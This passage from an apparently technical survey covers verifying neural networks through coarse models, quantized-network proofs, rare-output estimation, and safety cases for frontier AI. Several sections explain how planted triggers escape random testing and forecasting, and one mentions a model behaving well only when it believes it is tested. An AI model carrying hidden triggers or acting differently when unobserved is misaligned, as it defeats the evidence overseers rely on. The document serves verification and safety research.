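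Restoring a few neurons can be enough to repair a known disagreement between a reduced network and the original. Chau and colleagues removed half the neurons from several networks and, for each one, collected 1,000 images that the original and reduced versions labeled differently. Their most careful method tests each removed neuron and restores the most helpful one. It typically restored only one or two neurons to correct an image. A cruder method restored more neurons but gave better accuracy overall. Both methods start from an input on which the two networks are known to disagree. With an over-approximation, the proof tool searches the whole set of inputs for such a case, but a semantic method depends on someone supplying it.

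### Proofs about rounded networks

A proof about the original network doesn't carry over to a copy with fewer bits. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) describes earlier work in which Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner constructed a network that meets a requirement at some numerical precisions and violates it at others. They saw the same discrepancy in networks used in practice. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that a proof that treats numbers as exact reals can also fail for the floating-point code that runs the network.

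One solution is to verify the rounded network's exact arithmetic. Most proof tools rely on max(0, z) consisting of two straight lines. Rounding turns it into a staircase with up to 64 levels at 6 bits, which makes these tools very inefficient. Henzinger and colleagues instead translated the network's arithmetic into a logical formula about bits and simplified it before passing it to a solver. They tested whether small changes to an image could change the label given by a 6-bit digit classifier with about 53,000 parameters. With the smallest limit on those changes, they settled the question for all 99 images. With a limit four times as large, they settled it for 54 of 97, whereas the best earlier method settled one.

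They also proved that verifying rounded networks is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Verifying the same kind of network over real numbers is NP-complete, which computer scientists believe is easier. But the proof relies on letting the properties being checked combine individual bits of the outputs, beyond the usual inequalities between numbers. It also relies on writing the number of bits in binary, so that a short description can specify numbers billions of bits wide. With 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, anyone can confirm a violation by running the network once, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary rounded networks are harder to verify than networks over real numbers.

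Another solution is to bound how far rounding can move the output. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) does this for networks with both weights and activations rounded. It tries to prove that the original and rounded networks' outputs differ by less than a chosen amount on every input in a region. If a separate proof shows that the original network's output never exceeds 3.5 in that region, and the rounding error is always below 0.4, the rounded network's output can't exceed 4 there.

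QEBVerif bounds the error by following the difference between the two networks from layer to layer. Subtracting one network's possible output range from the other's would be far too pessimistic. If both outputs range from 0 to 10, subtraction allows an error of 10, even if the networks never differ by more than 0.1 on the same input. When the layer-by-layer bound is too loose, QEBVerif passes the whole problem to an exact solver.

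In tests with up to an hour per question, the first stage alone settled 60% of the questions, and adding the solver raised this to 89%. Large networks were still hard to verify. For their largest network, with 4,890 neurons, Zhang and colleagues used only the first stage, which proved 27 of 150 error bounds for the 8-bit version and one for the 4-bit version. For a network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, it proved 136 for the 8-bit version and 88 for the 4-bit version. Some of the bounds it failed to prove may be false.

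For classifiers, QEBVerif bounds the error only in the score of the class that the original network chose. This doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same, because rounding could still raise another class's score above that one. To guarantee the same label, it would be enough to prove that rounding changes every score by less than half the gap between the original network's top two scores.

### Letting counterexamples choose the number of bits

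Verification can also help decide how many bits each layer needs. *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) searches for the fewest bits, proposing a number for each layer, and a proof tool then looks for an input that the original and rounded networks label differently. If the tool finds one, the search has to propose a rounded network that gives that input the same label as the original. If the tool proves that no such input exists in the chosen regions, the procedure stops.

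For five ACAS Xu networks, the procedure assigned each layer between 5 and 14 bits. The first proposal passed in every completed run, so the experiments never tested whether counterexamples lead to a better choice. The digit classifiers were harder to verify, although they had at most 35 neurons. The proof tool ran out of time when all 784 pixels could vary, and finished only when Matos and colleagues let at most ten vary.

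The proofs also covered only a region around one example of each class. A network that classified iris flowers matched its rounded version throughout these regions, but rounding lowered its accuracy on test data from 93.3% to 83.3%. One digit classifier's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 86.7%, while a rounding method without such a proof lowered it by only 0.7 percentage points. A rounded network can therefore provably match the original on a few small regions and still behave quite differently on ordinary inputs.

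### Whether fewer bits make a network less robust

Zhang and colleagues compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a small digit classifier on 90 input regions. The 8-bit version was more robust (it more often kept the same label throughout a region), and its rounding errors were generally smaller. They suspect this holds more widely, because a small change to the input is more likely to cause a large jump in a neuron's value when the steps are coarse.

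Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, trained networks with 100 hidden neurons at weight precisions from 1 to 10 bits, then altered the inputs with a simple attack. On a digit classifier, higher precision improved accuracy under weak attacks but reduced it under stronger ones, where networks with 1-bit weights were the most accurate. On an artificial task with two interlocking spirals, low-precision networks did little better than chance even without an attack.

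Gorsline and colleagues attribute the digit results to margin. A network with precise weights can draw a boundary very close to the training examples. This helps it separate similar classes, but it also means a small change to an example can push it across the boundary. Coarse weights keep the boundary farther away on average.

The studies' results may differ because Gorsline and colleagues rounded the weights during training, so their networks could adapt, whereas Zhang and colleagues rounded a finished network. The evidence from Gorsline and colleagues is also weaker, since resisting one simple attack doesn't prove that a network is robust. They acknowledge that their attack may have failed in some cases because it had no useful gradient to follow. Both studies used tiny networks, so neither shows whether a particular 4-bit language model is safer than the original.

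### Limits on comparing networks with automata

Verification is harder still for recurrent networks, because the input can have any length. Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that no algorithm can always decide whether such a network matches a probabilistic automaton. They take any computer program and build a network that simulates it. The network gives the same probabilities as a single-state automaton as long as the program keeps running, and different ones if it halts. Deciding whether the two match would therefore decide whether the program ever halts, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

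The comparison becomes possible if we limit it to strings below a certain length, but it can still take exponential time. Accepting a tolerance also helps. Suppose the network's probabilities for all strings add up to 1, and we want to know whether the network and the automaton ever assign a string probabilities that differ by more than 0.01. We can list strings until they account for at least 99% of the total probability in each model. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most 0.01 in both models, so the two probabilities can't differ by more than that.

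This tolerance can miss rare behavior. A string would pass even if the network gave it a probability of 0.5% and the automaton gave it zero, and long strings usually have far smaller probabilities. A useful tolerance would therefore have to be extremely small, which would make the list of strings enormous. Marzouk and de la Higuera also proved that computing the largest difference between the two probabilities, for strings up to a given length, is NP-hard even for a network that needs only 2 bits per weight.

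These are worst-case results about networks that researchers built to be difficult. They rule out a fast method that works for every network, but a proof may still be practical for a particular one, especially if its training pulled equivalent states together.

### Larger networks and harmful text

Most of the networks in these verification studies had between a few dozen and a few thousand neurons. Tools have since analyzed much larger ones, such as the image network with 13.6 million neurons that Singh and colleagues studied in 2026. Even a tool that could handle the largest language models would need a precise rule to check.

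A verification question specifies a condition that defines the inputs and one that the outputs must satisfy. For ACAS Xu, both are inequalities between a few numbers. A language model outputs a probability for each next token, and no inequality between those probabilities separates harmful text from harmless text. Whether a passage is harmful depends on its meaning, what the user asked and sometimes facts about the world. The same description of a poison could appear in a safety leaflet or in instructions for using the poison.

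A ban on a list of phrases is easy to state precisely, but a model can express the same content in other words or another language. Counting refusals by matching fixed phrases can go wrong for the same reason.

Another option is to attach a second network that scores text for harm and prove that the score never exceeds a limit. The proof would then be about the score, which can differ from the actual harm. If the second network gives a low score to harmful instructions written in code, the language model could produce them without exceeding the limit.

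The input condition is also hard to handle. Suppose a developer wants to cover every possible five-token trigger at a fixed place in a prompt, for a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary. There are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, far too many to test, so a proof would be very valuable. An interval method could enclose the vectors for all 50,000 tokens in one box, but the box would also contain countless vectors that don't match any token. The bounds would probably be so loose that almost every rule would produce a false alarm. The model also writes one token at a time and reads each one back, so a 100-token reply can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms.

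Narrower rules are easier to verify. A developer might try to prove that, for every prompt in a small set, the model's most likely first token begins a refusal. That is an inequality between probabilities, so a tool could check it. But the proof wouldn't guarantee a refusal, because a reply can open with an apology and then comply, and a model that samples its tokens will sometimes produce a less likely opening.

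## How much testing would bound what a coarse model misses?

Random testing can bound how often a coarse model misses unsafe behavior, but a tighter bound takes more tests. Bounding the miss rate at one in a billion with 95% confidence takes about three billion tests without a miss. The bound applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs, so it offers little protection against a planted trigger.

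### From the coarse model to the network

Suppose a developer draws inputs at random from a fixed distribution. Whenever the network is unsafe, the coarse model is either unsafe too or safe. The two can't both be unsafe more often than the coarse model is unsafe, so

P(network unsafe) ≤ P(coarse model unsafe) + P(network unsafe and coarse model safe).

If the coarse model is unsafe on 0.2% of inputs and misses the network's unsafe behavior on another 0.05%, the network is unsafe on at most 0.25%.

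The last term counts only misses. False alarms raise the first term, which loosens the bound, but they can't hide a failure. Fidelity counts both kinds of disagreement, so 1 − F could replace the last term, though 1 − F may be much larger than the term it replaces.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues use this argument to prove the guarantee for their property-directed search. The search reports success only when its automaton never breaks the rule, so the first term is zero and only the misses need to be bounded.

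For a single rule, the coarse model doesn't save any tests, because the developer has to run the network on every test input to look for misses and could check its outputs against the rule directly. The coarse model helps when there are many rules, because a bound on how often the network accepts strings that the automaton rejects also limits how often the network breaks any rule the automaton obeys, including rules nobody has written yet.

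### Counting clean tests

Suppose the miss rate is ε or higher. Each independent test then has at most a 1 − ε chance of showing no miss, so the chance of n clean tests in a row is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). This chance is no more than γ if

n ≥ ln(1/γ)/ε.

After that many clean tests, the developer can say with confidence 1 − γ that the miss rate is below ε. Khmelnitsky and colleagues set both ε and γ to 0.0005, which gives about 15,200 tests. For a system handling a billion requests a day, a miss rate of 0.0005 would mean 500,000 daily misses.

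| Miss rate to rule out | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence | Misses a day at that rate, with a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.95% takes only about 2.5 times as many tests, while lowering the bound on the miss rate by a factor of ten always takes ten times as many.

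For plain random testing, Khmelnitsky and colleagues give the formula ln(2/ε)/(2γ²). This has ε and γ swapped, but the result is the same because they set the two equal. The formula gives 16.6 million tests, far more than 15,200, because it comes from a general inequality that also covers test runs with some failures.

A developer who corrects the coarse model after finding an error has to test it again on new inputs. Each round gives a faulty model another chance to pass by luck, so the probabilities allowed for each round must add up to no more than the total allowed, γ. Khmelnitsky and colleagues allow γ/2 for the first round, γ/4 for the second, and so on. With their settings, each round needs about 1,400 more tests than the one before, and the tenth round needs about 29,100 tests.

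### What a guarantee can leave out

Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee PAC, for "probably approximately correct". *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) extends it to grammars for nested structures, such as balanced brackets. The method needs only a network's yes-or-no answers, so it also works on transformers.

Da Silva and Yovine started from a procedure that never runs the network on strings with unmatched brackets and records all of them as rejected. A grammar can then pass the PAC test against these records even if the network accepts many of those strings. When they ran the network on such strings and let the learner use the results, the automaton for one transformer trained on brackets grew from two states to as many as 53.

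If the network accepts even one unbalanced string, no grammar of this type can fully describe it. Failing to find such a string does not give a PAC bound, because the tested strings come from the learner's queries rather than from a fixed distribution.

Triggers show how much test results can depend on the distribution of test inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only when eight particular tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary appear at a fixed place in the prompt. If a tester picks tokens uniformly at random, the chance of hitting the trigger is 1/50,000⁸, or about 2.6 × 10⁻³⁸ per test. A tester running a billion tests a second would need, on average, about 90 billion times the age of the universe to find it.

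The bound from the clean tests would still be correct, since the model almost never misbehaves on random tokens. But an attacker who knows the trigger will always use it, and the model may then misbehave every time.

A bound on the miss rate in testing applies to another distribution only if something limits how much the two distributions differ. If the miss rate in testing is at most ε, and no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, then the miss rate in use is at most kε. A developer might be able to justify a small k for a modest change in what users ask about, but for the attacker with the eight-token trigger, k is about 4 × 10³⁷.

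### Calculating the unexplored part

In some small systems, a developer can calculate a limit on the misses instead of sampling. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026), Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb did this for a small transformer that plans the steps for manufacturing a part. For each input, they built a tree of possible outputs one token at a time, adding a branch for every token with a probability of at least 0.5%. They assigned the remaining probability to a state for unexplored outputs, along with any path whose total probability fell below 0.01%.

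The network's true chance of breaking a rule is at least the total probability of the rule-breaking paths in the tree, and at most that total plus the unexplored probability. If the tree contains no violation but leaves 2% of the probability unexplored, the true chance could be anywhere from zero to 2%. Spieker and colleagues therefore warn that finding no violation doesn't prove there is none. To narrow the range, they expand the most probable unexplored branches.

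One version of the planner got every test case right when it always chose the most likely token. It still gave more than 9% of its probability to other outputs, which could appear if the system sampled tokens from its probabilities instead.

The planner has a vocabulary of only 53 tokens, and the trees stopped at a depth of 20. Ruling out a one-in-a-billion failure in a chat model this way would mean exploring all but a billionth of the probability, which is spread over an enormous number of possible replies.

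### Estimating rare outputs

Other methods estimate probabilities that are too small for plain sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four of them on transformers with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top prediction. Wu and Hilton used 4.3 billion random samples to choose tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

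Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If the alteration makes an input a million times more likely, each occurrence of that input counts as one millionth of an occurrence. A third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's final internal states and splits each into two parts. It treats the parts as independent and recombines them, which turns 65,000 recorded states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The fourth fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

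Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve barely beat using the best single guess for every token. But importance sampling gives an estimate of zero unless it finds an input that produces the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. It is infeasible to find an input with a chosen hash, yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

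A secret trigger poses a similar search problem. QLD doesn't need to find the trigger, but it builds its artificial states from recorded ones. If the trigger moves the state in a direction absent from the recordings, QLD will probably miss it too.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tests a staged method on the same models and inputs. The method draws simulated internal states from a distribution fitted to recorded ones, and at each stage keeps those that come closest to producing the target token. If a tenth of the states pass each of nine stages, the token's estimated probability is one in a billion.

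This method was less biased than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. The better method depended on how Parulekar and Liu weighted overestimates and underestimates. QLD tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities, so it did better when they penalized underestimates heavily. The true values are also uncertain, since 4.3 billion samples contain only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion output.

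Some simulated states may not correspond to any real input, and Parulekar and Liu call the estimates diagnostic evidence, not certification. They also describe *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), whose method replaces sampling with calculation but applies to simple networks with random, untrained weights.

All these experiments used inputs made of independent random tokens and a single output token. Real failures usually involve meaningful prompts and long answers.

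### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

A language model can also give a rare harmful answer to a prompt it usually answers safely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five chat models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 sampled answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

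To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they altered the model's internal states to make it less likely to refuse, then used importance sampling to correct for the change. The results matched those of plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, another model classifies the answers as harmful or harmless, so the estimates leave out any harm that this second model fails to recognize.

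The altered model must also produce the same kinds of failure as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which changes the model's weights instead, cautions that the samples can't rule out other routes to the failure.

Even an accurate estimate for one prompt can give little information about similar prompts. The model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering one request about spreading xenophobia harmfully. Among 25 ordinary rewordings of that request, the highest chance was 19%.

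### Clusters that guide the sampling

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses clusters of internal states to decide which partial answers to continue. Suppose a model begins 100 answers to a prompt, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, k-means puts 98 of them in one cluster and two in another. The method then continues 50 answers from each cluster, dropping some and copying others, and divides each cluster's total weight equally among its 50 answers. Each answer in the small cluster then has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five of these are toxic and no others are, the estimated probability of a toxic answer is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

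Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average for any choice of clusters. If k-means puts a rare, dangerous state in the same cluster as ordinary ones, the estimate becomes noisier but not biased. An extracted automaton could lose the behavior entirely after the same mistake, but here the original model still generates every token.

They tested the method on a small story-writing model with a prompt that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts.

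| Grouping of partial stories | Error of the average estimate | Runs with an estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.8% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity score | 49.7% | 5.9% |
| Internal states first, toxicity score later (three versions) | 1.0% to 4.3% | 2.9% to 8.8% |

The small errors in the last row are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. The reference value comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million samples, so it is uncertain by more than a quarter. The errors are also for averages over many runs, and single runs varied by more than the estimate itself. The best version needed a little under half as many samples as plain sampling.

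On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the errors were 14% to 26% in three categories. The harmful answers there were much more common, at 0.25% to 3.8% of samples.

### Forecasting from a small sample

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the highest probability that any single request will produce an unwanted behavior when a model receives far more requests than its developers tested. They measure this probability for each test request. They then apply a transformation suggested by extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, and fit a line to the ten highest values.

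For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast for the worst request in 100,000 is therefore 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some forecasts were off by far more than a factor of ten. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous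 error.

The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues tested it on at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had measured. Angell and colleagues also forecast worst-case risk successfully, but they only used 30% of a set of requests to forecast the risk in the other 70%. The method also assumes that the worst cases follow the trend of the less bad ones. A planted trigger breaks this assumption because requests without the trigger may show no trend toward the behavior.

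### Applying these methods to a coarse model

None of these estimation and forecasting studies measures how often a network and its coarse model disagree. Liu and colleagues come closest to using a coarse model, but they use their clusters only to guide sampling. In principle, a developer could define the rare event as "the network is unsafe and the coarse model is safe" and estimate its probability directly. If a rounded language model replaces the original, the event would instead be that the rounded model is unsafe where the original is safe.

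The staged method and the clustered sampling would also need a score that rises as an input or partial answer gets closer to a miss. The gap between the two models' harm scores could serve as that score, but it may stay near zero until a trigger appears. In that case, an estimate of zero would be weaker evidence than the same number of random tests that found no misses, because the search may simply have failed.

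## What would a safety case have to show about a coarse model?

A safety case that relies on a coarse model has to show that the model leaves out none of the network's unsafe behavior. Showing that the coarse model is safe is much easier, but that alone proves nothing about the network.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

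*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The method divides a safety case into claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments that connect the two. Developers must also write down the side-claims each step depends on.

In one hypothetical example, the claim is that a company would need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI model offline. Three smaller claims about the stages of the response support this, but only together with a side-claim that there is no delay between stages. The evidence for one stage is a successful test of the emergency procedure.

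A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the quality of the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason why the evidence, even if sound, doesn't support the claim. In the cyberattack example, evidence that staff would ignore the procedure under pressure is a defeater, because it suggests the test was unrealistic. Developers using Assurance 2.0 search for defeaters, try to answer them, then judge whether they can accept the doubts that remain.

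### An example argument

Suppose a hospital wants a recurrent network to control a drug pump. Every second, the network reads whether the patient's heart rate and blood pressure are low, normal or high, then raises, lowers or holds the dose. Raising the dose while blood pressure is low could kill the patient. The developers have clustered the network's internal states and built an automaton from the clusters. They also state a set of input sequences, namely those in which no reading jumps directly between low and high. Their argument has three claims:

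- Reachability: on every sequence in the set, the automaton never raises the dose while blood pressure is low.
- Containment: on every sequence in the set, the network does nothing that the automaton excludes.
- Scope: in this hospital, the pump receives only sequences in the set.

Together, these claims imply that the network never raises the dose while blood pressure is low. For a sequence x, N(x) is the set of actions the network takes, M(x) is the set of actions the automaton allows, and U is the set of unsafe actions. Containment means that N(x) is a subset of M(x), and reachability means that M(x) and U share no actions, so N(x) and U share none either. Because this argument is valid, any doubt has to be about whether the claims are true.

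A computer can check reachability in seconds if the automaton has a few hundred states. But passing this check isn't enough, because an automaton with a single state that always holds the dose would also pass. One automaton that Weiss and colleagues extracted from a network followed the intended rule perfectly, but the network itself wrongly accepted "aca11". For that pair, the equivalent of reachability was true but containment was false. An automaton that allows every action satisfies containment whatever the network does, but fails the reachability check.

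Most of the serious defeaters therefore concern containment. A sequence on which the network raises the dose and the automaton doesn't would rebut the containment claim. If the developers tested containment on the recordings they used to build the automaton, that would undermine their evidence, because close agreement on those recordings was almost guaranteed. Agreement on a million new recordings from the ward would be much better evidence, but the possibility that the network has a trigger that never occurs on the ward would undercut it, because the two would agree on all million recordings even if such a trigger existed.

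Weak support for containment limits confidence in the whole argument. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case with seven necessary components and found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). For the pump, suppose the developers are 99.9% sure of each of reachability and scope but only 80% sure of containment. If the doubts are independent, their confidence in the conclusion is 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.8, or about 79.8%. Further checks on the automaton's own safety could not raise it above 80%.

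These percentages are more useful for finding the weakest claim than for deciding whether to approve the pump. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, give little weight to the absolute values. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, only one of whom had a positive opinion of such calculations.

### Matching the guarantee to the decision

Every coarse model is a simplification, so the developers need to decide how accurate it has to be. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) draw on the philosopher Catherine Elgin and call useful simplifications "felicitous falsehoods". They want a safety case to show that each one is true enough for the decision at hand. An automaton that contains only some of the network's mistakes may be true enough for choosing what to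 test next, because the developers only miss a lead when it leaves one out. They would need a much stronger guarantee to justify leaving the pump unattended.

The possible guarantees run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Guarantee | Rare behavior | Off-distribution inputs | Triggered behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fidelity | Only if disagreements are rarer than the behavior | No | No |
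| Unsafe-input recall on known harms | Only the harms tested | Only the kinds tested | Only known triggers |
| Statistical bound for a stated distribution | Yes, down to the rate tested | Only with a limit on how far use can differ from testing | Only if the test distribution includes the trigger often enough |
| Proven error bound with margins | Yes, wherever the margin exceeds the error | Yes, under the same condition | Yes, under the same condition |
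| Over-approximation on a stated input set | Yes, within the set | Yes, within the set | Yes, within the set |

Average fidelity is very weak evidence of containment, because the few sequences on which the automaton and the network disagree could include every dangerous dose increase.

The order of the next two guarantees is debatable. A collection of known harms can include a failure too rare for random testing to find, but random testing can find failures that nobody thought to collect, so it makes sense to use both.

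A statistical bound also weakens the conclusion from "the network never makes a dangerous increase" to "it does so on, say, fewer than one in a million of the ward's usual sequences". Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that developers can trade the strength of a claim against the confidence it deserves. For a pump, the weaker claim may be good enough, since the hospital can compare the rate with that of nurses who set doses by hand. But the weaker claim offers no protection against someone who has planted a trigger and can use it at will.

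An error bound proves containment at each step where the margin is larger than the error, provided the bound holds for every state the network can reach, not just the recorded ones. At other steps, the pump needs a fallback, such as holding the dose and calling a nurse. Running the original network instead wouldn't show that the step is safe, because the network's own safety is in question.

An over-approximation makes containment true by construction but makes the other claims harder to establish. The reachability check fails on spurious counterexamples until developers refine the automaton. If a loose sensor makes a reading jump from low to high, the sequence falls outside the stated set and the proof no longer applies. The pump can detect such a jump exactly and switch to its fallback, so scope is easy to enforce here. It is much harder to define a set that covers everything people might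 type into a chat model and is still small enough for a proof.

### The build in use and states it has never visited

Whichever guarantee the developers choose, the network they examined must be the network in the pump. Rounding or even a little further training can change how a network behaves. A digital fingerprint of the weights file would reveal a changed weight but not a different cache format or a different program for running the network, so the safety case has to specify those too.

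For a language model, the specification also has to include the prompts, tools and filters around it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a safety case that left this unclear. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro covered only the language model or also its memory, tools and guardrails. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

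A company that builds a product on someone else's model has even less evidence to rely on. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note that frontier developers don't currently offer customers a safety case for the model as a component. Even if they did, a proof of containment for the original model wouldn't apply to a copy that the customer had rounded or trained further.

Unless the developers have a proof that covers every state the network can reach, the pump should also flag internal states unlike any the developers used to make the partition. The automaton still assigns such a state to a region, but nobody has evidence about what the network does from there. The developers could record how far ordinary states lie from the center of their region, and the pump could flag anything farther away. It could also flag any move between regions that never occurs in the recordings.

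The threshold is hard to set. If the network updates once a second and the pump flags one ordinary state in 1,000, the pump will raise about 3.6 false alarms an hour, and nurses will soon ignore them. To limit false alarms to one a day, the developers need a threshold that only one ordinary state in 86,400 exceeds. They can't estimate that threshold well without recording many times 86,400 states.

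Flagging also can't detect a trigger that leads to familiar-looking states, as in the chat model Li and colleagues studied, so it supplements the evidence for containment but can't replace it.

### How close practice is

Researchers have used an understanding of a network's internal workings to prove how accurate it is at minimum, but only for very small networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Running a transformer on every possible list would also prove its accuracy, but the proof would be long. For example, there are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. A compact proof covers many lists at once by using an explanation of how the transformer finds the largest number. Explanations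 that were more faithful to the transformer gave tighter bounds.

Such a proof covers every list, including rare ones that a random sample might miss. But accuracy is an average, so a proven accuracy of 99% on 16.8 million lists would still allow wrong answers on about 168,000 of them, which could include every list that matters for safety. To support containment, the proof would have to bound the errors on the safety-relevant lists separately.

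For large models, the interpretability needed for such proofs is still a long way off. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) count a network as understood if people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Accurate prediction on arbitrary inputs would be enough to establish containment, but they judged the field still far from most of its goals. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still considered it unclear whether current methods are adequate for the crucial failures that behavioral tests handle poorly.

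Companies have published safety arguments that rest on other kinds of evidence. Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned AI model, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, would need to be both very stealthy and aware of its own situation to cause severe harm. The company then used behavioral tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these traits.

The external reviewers objected mainly to the premise that connects the test results to real harm, which has the same role as containment in the pump argument. They cited a 2012 error at the trading firm Knight Capital as a counterexample. A faulty software release, with no stealth involved, sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. If an ordinary mistake can do that much damage, a model that fails a stealth test may still be dangerous.

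Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, none of which concerns a coarse model. It separates misalignment that appears across many situations from "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. Triggered behavior is context-dependent. Anthropic considers severe, unknown misalignment of the widespread kind very unlikely. For the context-dependent kind, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

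Zvi Mowshowitz, in the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the arguments for this claim weak and based mostly on Anthropic's experience with its models. He also questions the division, because the narrow circumstance could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. Such a model could behave well in every test but badly in much of its real use.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the same claims for the evaluation organization METR. Their best guess was also that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

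Reviewers can therefore accept a conclusion without accepting the case for it. The same distinction came up over the risk of AI automating research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

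An argument from limited capabilities doesn't require a faithful coarse model, because it concerns what the network can't do at all. But it weakens as models improve. Reviewers of Google DeepMind's case point out that developers are working to add some of the abilities the case says are missing. Once a model is capable of serious harm, a safety case has to argue that safeguards would prevent that harm or that the model wouldn't attempt it. The second argument needs evidence about how the network behaves on untested inputs. A coarse model could supply that evidence only if containment held on those inputs.

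### Criticism of safety cases themselves

Feakins and colleagues object that most safety cases for frontier AI start too late. Developers typically argue that a finished system is safe because they found nothing wrong with it, but in aviation, test flights are one step in a much longer argument about the decisions engineers made throughout development. Feakins and colleagues warn that without that history, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

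This objection applies strongly to a coarse model extracted just before release. Developers may never find a planted trigger in the finished network, but they can make one less likely by controlling who can add training data. They can also train the network in ways that make its states easier to merge safely, and repeat the containment tests after every update. Such evidence doesn't depend on the automaton capturing every failure.

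Cotra (2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*) thinks it is premature to talk about auditing safety cases, because AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove and the field lacks settled ways to measure that risk. Cotra would rather have companies and outside investigators produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

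A containment claim is precise. If the developers publish the stated set, the automaton and the network, anyone can disprove the claim by finding a single sequence that violates it. Outsiders can't tell from an average fidelity score alone which failures the automaton leaves out.

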